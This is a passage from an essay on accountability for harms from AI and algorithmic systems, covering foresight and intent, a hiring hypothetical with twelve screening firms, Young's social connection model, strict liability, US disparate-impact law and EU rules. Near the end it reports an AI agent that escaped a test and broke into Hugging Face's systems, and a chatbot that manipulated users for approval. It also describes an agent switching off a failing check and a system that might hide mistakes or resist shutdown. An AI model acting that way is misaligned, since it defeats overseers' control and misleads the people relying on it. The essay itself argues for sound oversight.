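Comparing cases can help show whether intention or foresight matters more to blame. Two companies could run the ranking town with the same software and the same objective. The first learns from a test before the launch that people who have quit will struggle to find work, and launches anyway. The second runs every sensible test and finds nothing, because the harm depends on an unusual habit of local employers. The intention behind the objective is the same, but the first company is much more to blame. Robodebt had no learned objective at all, yet the officials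 who defended it after 2017 were to blame because they had been warned. In these cases, blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and what they could have done about it.

Hilbert partly concedes this, because he says that liability does not require anyone to have intended the specific harm, only that people's decisions made that type of harm a foreseeable risk. He needs this concession because, if responsibility depended only on how specific an intention was, a company could reduce its responsibility by setting a vague objective and never asking how the system met it. Judging the company by what it should have known prevents this, but that is the ordinary standard of negligence.

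Intention still has a useful role in his argument. An investigator can identify the people who chose the objective, the data and the safeguards, and who could have chosen differently, and ask them what they expected. Tracing these choices also rules out the excuse that the software learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

But if responsibility depends mostly on foresight, people need to agree on what someone had to foresee. Anyone can foresee that a new product might harm somebody, but almost nobody can foresee that a particular worker will lose a particular job because of it. Matthias describes harms narrowly and finds that nobody could have predicted them, while Hilbert reaches the opposite conclusion by describing them broadly. A reasonable compromise is to describe a harm just specifically enough to suggest a precaution. "People who have quit may stop getting offers" is specific enough,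 because an engineer who thought of it would know what to check.

### When every system is acceptable on its own

Hilbert's five layers belong to one system. It is less clear what they imply when many systems cause a harm together.

Suppose the employers' town has twelve firms, and each uses screening software from a different supplier. Each program ranks applicants slightly higher if they have no gaps in their work history. There are usually plenty of such applicants, so a woman who has a gap because she left a dangerous job never gets an interview. She would have a realistic chance of finding work if at least three firms would consider her. If only one firm screened this way, it would hardly affect her. Because all twelve do, she is shut out, and she would still be shut out if a single firm stopped.

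In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a method for investigating accidents that involve many AI agents. In simple cases, a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest group it belongs to that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. If two robots each send a command that would have caused the accident by itself, both would have had to act differently to prevent it, so each scores 1/2. Three of the twelve firms would have had to act differently for the woman to have a chance, so each firm scores 1/3. The twelve scores add up to four, which shows that they measure how far each firm was involved and are not shares of a single total.

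Under Du and Chen's method, however, an involved party is culpable only if it also breached a duty of its own. If each firm's screening is lawful, ordinary and reasonable considered alone, all twelve firms are involved but none is culpable.

Hilbert says that surprising large-scale effects still originate in human choices. That is true of the twelve firms, but also of the X's and O's on Schelling's board. The programs' objectives trace back to twelve people who wanted reliable staff and had no reason to expect that anyone would be shut out. Responsibility would be easier to trace if one supplier had sold all twelve firms the same software, since that supplier might have been able to see the woman's rejections accumulate. The applicants suing Workday make a similar point when they say that it used the same screening system across its customers.

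Hilbert could answer with his last layer, the duty to watch for harm and correct it. The firms could not foresee the joint effect when they installed their software, but they can once a researcher or regulator has published evidence of it. Any firm that then carries on is knowingly contributing to the harm. He also notes that when courts cannot divide a harm among its contributors, they can already hold each one liable for all of it.

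It would be odd if a harm became nobody's fault because enough firms had joined in. That would happen if each of the twelve firms were excused on the grounds that stopping alone would achieve nothing, since the woman needs three firms to consider her. Each firm can reasonably publish its rejection rates and support a rule that binds all twelve. A firm that refuses to do even that has breached a duty of its own and can be blamed.

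A manager at one of the firms could fairly answer that nobody could have​ made this demand before the evidence came out.

The duty begins only when someone discovers the joint effect, and no firm can discover it from its own records because they show only the applicants that firm rejected. The woman knows only about her own rejections. Until somebody combines those records, she can be out of work for years while all twelve firms truthfully say they had no reason to expect it.

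## Accountability that does not require intent

The woman whom twelve firms shut out of work has nobody to blame until someone combines their records. But blame is only one kind of accountability. People are accountable when they must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences, and they can be accountable even if they meant no harm and could not have foreseen any. A firm might have to help change an unjust arrangement, justify the power it holds, pay for damage, or meet a standard of conduct whatever its managers were thinking. Some of these obligations are already law, although the US government has been retreating from an important one since 2025.

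### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young, whose idea of shared responsibility without fault Hayward used, took her main example from the clothing trade. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) follows an order from the American retailer J.C. Penney to the Philippines. The retailer bought from an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner who pays too little can say that rivals would undercut him if he paid more, and most shoppers have never heard of him.

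Young calls the usual approach to responsibility the liability model. It means finding someone who caused the harm voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing, then blaming them, punishing them or making them pay compensation. She thinks this is right for managers who beat workers or break labour laws. But when one sweatshop closes, others open elsewhere, because the pressures that produced it remain.

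She therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This applies even if they followed every accepted rule, and some of those rules may be part of the problem. Finding one person guilty does not release the others. The responsibility is mainly about the future, since the harm is ongoing, and people can meet it only by acting together. Victims share it too, because they know the conditions best and have the most to gain.

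This suits harm from many interacting systems, because nobody has to trace the woman's unemployment to a particular firm. The twelve firms, their software suppliers and perhaps their customers all contribute to the way the town hires, but they do not all have to do the same amount about it. *Structural Responsibility* (Marin, 2024) lists four considerations that Young proposed for deciding what each person should do.

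| Consideration | Why it matters | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Some people can influence the process more than others | The largest employer, whose hiring rules smaller firms copy |
| Privilege | Those who benefit can usually afford to change | Firms that save money on recruitment |
| Interest | Those who suffer have the strongest reason to act and understand the problem best | People with gaps in their work history |
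| Collective ability | Some people already belong to a group that can act | Members of a union or chamber of commerce |

Young's example of collective ability is the student campaign against sweatshops around 2000. Students pressured their universities, which had more influence over the clothing trade than individual shoppers did, and several universities joined bodies that monitored working conditions.

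### Does the model let wrongdoers off?

If everyone is responsible and nobody is to blame, a wrongdoer can avoid being held to account. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model leads people to play down American voters' collective culpability for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. It would also be a poor response to Robodebt to say that the official who misled his colleagues shared responsibility with every taxpayer who wanted savings.

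Young replies that her model supplements liability and does not replace it, so people could still blame the official. She also has a practical reason for not blaming everyone else. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, and in a long supply chain they can always find someone.

The remaining case is a person who knows about her share of the responsibility and ignores it. Young left her book on the subject unfinished, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility for Justice* recounts. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword, objected that someone who ought to have acted for the past five years and didn't is now to blame for those years. Otherwise the duty always lies in the future and nobody ever fails to meet it.

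Marin describes two similar responses. Catherine Lu would blame any contributor who does not do their part. Alasia Nuti would blame powerful agents such as states, which can influence a structure, but not ordinary individuals, whose contributions are tiny. A combination of the two seems right for the town, where it is fair to blame a firm that ignores the combined records but harsh to blame a customer who keeps buying its bread.

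Marin objects that Young has people step out of their positions and act as citizens who try to persuade one another. Marin thinks people's positions give them power, and that they have a "structural responsibility" to use it in ways that disrupt the structure. The students could influence their universities partly because people saw them as respectable and well informed. In the town, a recruiter could interview applicants with gaps, and an engineer at a software supplier could propose removing the penalty.

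This gives people something more definite to do than "join with others". But one recruiter's interview changes little while eleven firms carry on as before, and she may lose her job for it. Marin accepts that ordinary people have this power when they act together, so her proposal still depends on coordination. It also falls short of accountability, because nobody in particular can demand an explanation from a recruiter who does nothing.

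### What, how and who

The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from power instead of injustice. In his view, power over people needs justifying even when it does them good, because it threatens their freedom, their equality with those who hold it, and their ability to govern themselves collectively. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, sets three standards for power that people exercise through AI:

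- What: they must use it for justified ends.
- How: they must follow fair procedures. They should treat like cases alike, give reasons, let people contest decisions, and face review and possible dismissal.
- Who: they must have the authority to make the decision.

Lazar illustrates the last standard with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phones to help trace the contacts of infected people. Apple and Google, whose systems run on most phones, chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that a public health authority should have made that choice.

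An inspector could apply these standards without knowing what anyone intended. In the ranking town, completed contracts may be a reasonable aim. But workers cannot see or appeal their rankings, and nobody gave the company authority over the town's labour market, so the system fails the last two standards whether or not managers meant to hold workers in place. Lazar (2024) adds in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that such power can be legitimate, so the remedy might be an appeals process or public control rather than abolition.

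The twelve firms are harder to judge because Lazar treats power as something that agents exercise. All twelve might pass, because each has a sensible aim, explains its rejections, hears appeals and has every right to choose its own staff, but the woman would still be out of work.

*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024), which builds on Young's work, argues for examining the combined influence of data-driven systems as well as their separate effects, and for considering a person's overall prospects instead of one decision at a time. If an inspector took this approach and applied Lazar's standards to the town's hiring as a whole, she would find that nobody had authority over it and nobody could hear an appeal. Her finding would describe what is wrong, but nobody would have to answer for it until the council made someone responsible.

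### Strict liability

Someone who is strictly liable must pay for harm she causes even if she did not intend it and took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. One argument for the rule is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes. Another is that the rule changes which activities people take up.

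Suppose a supplier expects its screening program to do £100,000 of harm a year to applicants. Testing would cost £40,000 a year and reduce the harm to £30,000. If the supplier is liable only for negligence, it will test the program and owe nothing for the remaining harm, because it has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must also pay the £30,000. If the program earns £60,000 a year before these costs, the supplier makes £20,000 under the negligence rule but loses £10,000 under strict liability, so it will not sell the program under strict liability. That is a good result if the program does more harm than good, but a bad one if it brings large benefits that the supplier cannot charge for.

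Making a careful firm pay for harm may seem unfair, but it is less unfair if payment does not imply blame. A firm can also insure against a bill in a way it cannot insure against disgrace. These reasons would not justify sending a careful engineer to prison.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to prove causation. To find work, the woman needed at least three of the twelve firms to consider her, so no single firm's screening made the difference. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise and try to improve US case law, considers a similar case. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls off. Any two of them would have been enough, so none of the three was necessary, but the Institute counts each as a cause. By the same reasoning, all twelve firms are causes, because any ten would have been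 enough to shut the woman out.

Combining this idea of causation with strict liability would give each firm a reason to change. Suppose the woman loses £24,000 in wages and the firms that caused the loss must share it equally. Each owes £2,000, and none can avoid paying by arguing that stopping alone would not have got her a job. If the screening is worth only £500 to a firm, it will save money by stopping. Other firms have the same reason to stop, and once three have done so, she has a realistic chance of a job and nobody owes anything.

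No such rule exists, and there are reasons to hesitate before adopting one. Employers may lawfully turn people down for most reasons, and a small bakery would have to pay for a pattern it could not see. The woman would also need the records of all twelve firms to prove her case.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape laws that depend on a state of mind by handing the work to software that has none. They propose a middle way between requiring intent and imposing strict liability everywhere. They would treat AI programs as agents that act for people and hold those people to objective standards, which compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

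In many areas, the law already assigns responsibility without proof of what someone actually intended. A court interprets a contract by what a reasonable person would take the parties to have meant, whatever they privately thought. It can also treat a nearly certain side effect as intended. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee managing someone else's money, replacing the human with a program would not lower the standard.

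Ayres and Balkin argue that lenient rules about intent exist to protect human freedom. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A chatbot has no such fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection. If a chatbot makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, they would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist.

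A person harmed by an AI system can go uncompensated if the company that made it took reasonable care. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist using ChatGPT got a false answer that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

Under this approach, it matters little whether an AI system really has intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a similar approach. They list factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

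Foreseeability matters much more. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that developers will say they could not have foreseen a harm because it came about in a new or obscure way, and argues that accepting this defense would misplace responsibility. That argument is convincing for one company's agent, but in the case of the twelve firms, each supplier may have tested its program properly. An objective standard would hold the suppliers responsible only if a reasonable supplier would also have asked what happens when everyone screens in the same way. Courts could come to expect suppliers to ask that question, although answering it would take more work than asking it.

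### Discrimination by effect

American discrimination law has included a form of accountability without intent for more than fifty years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

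The applicants suing Workday rely on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a hiring rule can be unlawful because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a firm that rejects anyone with a gap in their work history. Forty of the women have gaps, often because they have cared for children, and so do 15 of the men. Sixty women and 85 men pass, so the women's rate is 71 per cent of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated anything under 80 per cent as a warning sign. The firm would then have to show that the rule served a real business need, and it could still lose if another method would serve that need with less effect on women.

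Other parts of the law require intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it applied the same reading to Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Federal agencies had Title VI regulations that also covered discriminatory effects, but *Sandoval* prevented private individuals from suing under them.

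In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice removed it from its rules in December (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025), and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department has also removed it. Catherine Lhamon, who led civil rights enforcement at the Education Department under two Democratic presidents, told Walsh and Sawchuk that enforcement could suffer because intentional discrimination is harder to prove.

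The U.S. Department of Justice argues that an organisation may not know about an unintended disparity unless it investigates. To avoid liability, the Department says, the organisation must therefore pay for an analysis, and may feel obliged to treat people differently by race to change the result. The pressure to treat people differently is a serious objection, since a nervous employer might adjust its numbers without fixing the faulty test. But the need to investigate counts in favour of the doctrine here, since the twelve firms did harm because none of them had a reason to look.

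The retreat has not reached every area:

- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, dropped disparate impact from its rule on equal access to credit. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, and two organisations sued in October, as Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) explains. In November the bureau was also defending it before a judge in Washington, according to Perera (2026), in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*.
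- **Housing.** The housing department, HUD (2026), had adopted a rule on discriminatory effects in 2013 and proposed in January 2026 to withdraw it. Claims can continue without it because courts recognise them under the Fair Housing Act, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out. That Act also covers most home loans.
- **Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The federal agency that handles such complaints decided in 2025 to close them, but workers can still sue.
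- **State law.** Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would go on enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

New Jersey has gone furthest towards a rule that could deal with many interacting systems. It adopted detailed regulations on disparate impact in December 2025, and a trade association of mortgage lenders sued to block them the following September. According to National Law Review's *Mortgage Trade Group Challenges New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, the association objects, among other things, that a challenger can rely on national or local statistics without showing that a lender's policy caused a disparity among its own customers. The association thinks this makes lenders responsible for other people's conduct. It says a 2015 Supreme Court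 decision on housing requires a challenger to identify the specific policy that caused the disparity.

That requirement protects a lender from blame for inequality it did not cause. But it also protects each of the twelve firms, since the harm appears only in statistics for the whole town. To avoid both blaming lenders unfairly and letting the firms escape liability, a rule would probably have to allow an inquiry based on town-wide figures but require more evidence before anyone had to pay.

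### European rules on effects

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The ban has applied since February 2025.

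The words "or the effect" mean that a company cannot defend itself just by saying it had another aim. But the word "purposefully", which describes the technique, seems to require intent again. The European Commission's guidelines reduce that problem because they allow the ban to cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. This could include a chatbot like the one that learned to manipulate users to get a thumbs-up. The ban would probably not cover a feed that makes millions of people very slightly more hostile, because the harm to each person is too small.

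The Digital Services Act is better suited to small effects on many people. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design or use at least once a year, including foreseeable harm to elections, fundamental rights and mental health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their work, and approved researchers can ask for data. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules through addictive features such as infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations.

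A platform has these duties whatever it intends, although the Commission can fine it only for breaking them intentionally or negligently. Each platform assesses its own service, so a harm that arises from several platforms together could still be missing from their reports. European regulators do publish a yearly overview of the risks that recur across platforms, and someone might at least notice such a harm there.

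The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly including software and AI. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. That would help a victim who cannot see inside a model. But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, not lost wages or discrimination by themselves. Makers can also usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so some of the harms Matthias worried about would still go uncompensated.

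### Prices without an agreement

Competition law has the opposite difficulty, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between firms. The learning programs kept prices high in simulations without one. The law rightly allows a firm to watch its rival's prices and respond to them, since nobody could run a petrol station while ignoring the price across the road.

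In its case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, the US Justice Department could point to an agreement in the contracts under which landlords shared their data. The department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and that RealPage used this data to help them all charge more. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing. Among other limits, it would stop using rivals' confidential data to recommend rents, and would train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old.

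A federal appeals court reached a different result in August 2025, when it held that hotels in Las Vegas had not unlawfully restrained trade just by licensing the same pricing software. The software had not pooled the hotels' confidential information. Two petrol stations with separate pricing programs would be in an even stronger legal position, although motorists might pay just as much extra.

British law lets the competition authority investigate a whole market and, if something about it harms competition, order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2009 its predecessor ordered the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted on this basis. An authority with this power could make petrol stations change their software whether or not there was any collusion. The drawback is that a firm may have to give up a lawful and profitable practice because of how it combines with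 other firms' practices.

If the laws described above applied in the hypothetical town, they would help the woman with a gap in her work history less than one might expect.

| Law | Does it require intent? | Could she use it against the twelve firms? |
|---|---|---|
| US employment law on disparate impact | No | Perhaps, if penalising gaps disadvantages women, but she would have to challenge each firm's own screening |
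| EU ban on manipulative AI | Not to distort behaviour | No, because the software judged her and did not manipulate her |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Only for fines | No, unless the firms hired through a very large platform such as LinkedIn, and even then regulators would take the lead |
| EU product liability | No | Not for lost wages alone |
| US law on price-fixing and similar agreements | It requires an agreement | Only if the firms had coordinated their hiring |

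### No one to punish

Accountability rules that do not require intent can still fail if their consequences do not reach the decision-maker. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) compares a scientist and an AI agent who each have to rescue a failed computer simulation. Either could make the simulation finish by switching off a check that shows something is wrong. The scientist knows that doing so could end her career, while the agent has no career to lose. Engineers may retrain the agent afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards that as repairing a tool, not as holding anyone to account.

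The agent's owner may be liable and so has a reason to restrict it, but liability restrains the agent only through controls the owner sets up in advance. DeBardeleben's example is an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. He recommends that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and check it. He is wary of giving AI systems something to lose, because a system that feared punishment might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

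It may also be unclear who the owner is. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on non-human legal persons, which have been recognised for two thousand years and include companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace, but an AI agent can act without any such person. Requiring every agent to have a named human representative would deal with some of these cases, but would not by itself give that person control of the agent.

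### Duties that everyone shares

Because all twelve firms share the responsibility for finding out the combined effect of their screening, each may wait for another to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma".

Suppose that combining the hiring records would cost one firm £2,000 and that every firm would then gain £10,000, perhaps by avoiding a scandal. Each firm would rather pay than see nothing happen, but would most like another firm to pay. If the firms cannot coordinate and all reason the same way, each will volunteer with a probability that makes volunteering and waiting equally attractive. This happens when the chance that nobody else volunteers equals the cost divided by the gain, or 0.2. With two firms, each volunteers 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4 per cent. With twelve, each volunteers only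 about 14 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17 per cent.

Young's considerations are useful because real firms are not identical. If everyone can see that the largest employer has the most power, or that the chamber of commerce already meets every month, it is obvious whom to ask. But Young leaves each party to judge what to do, so the largest employer can decide that its efforts are better spent elsewhere.

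The council could avoid the dilemma by naming who has to act. If it required every firm to send its rejections to one auditor, no firm would have to volunteer, and the auditor would see all twelve of the woman's rejections. If the auditor then did nothing, the woman would know whom to ask for an explanation.
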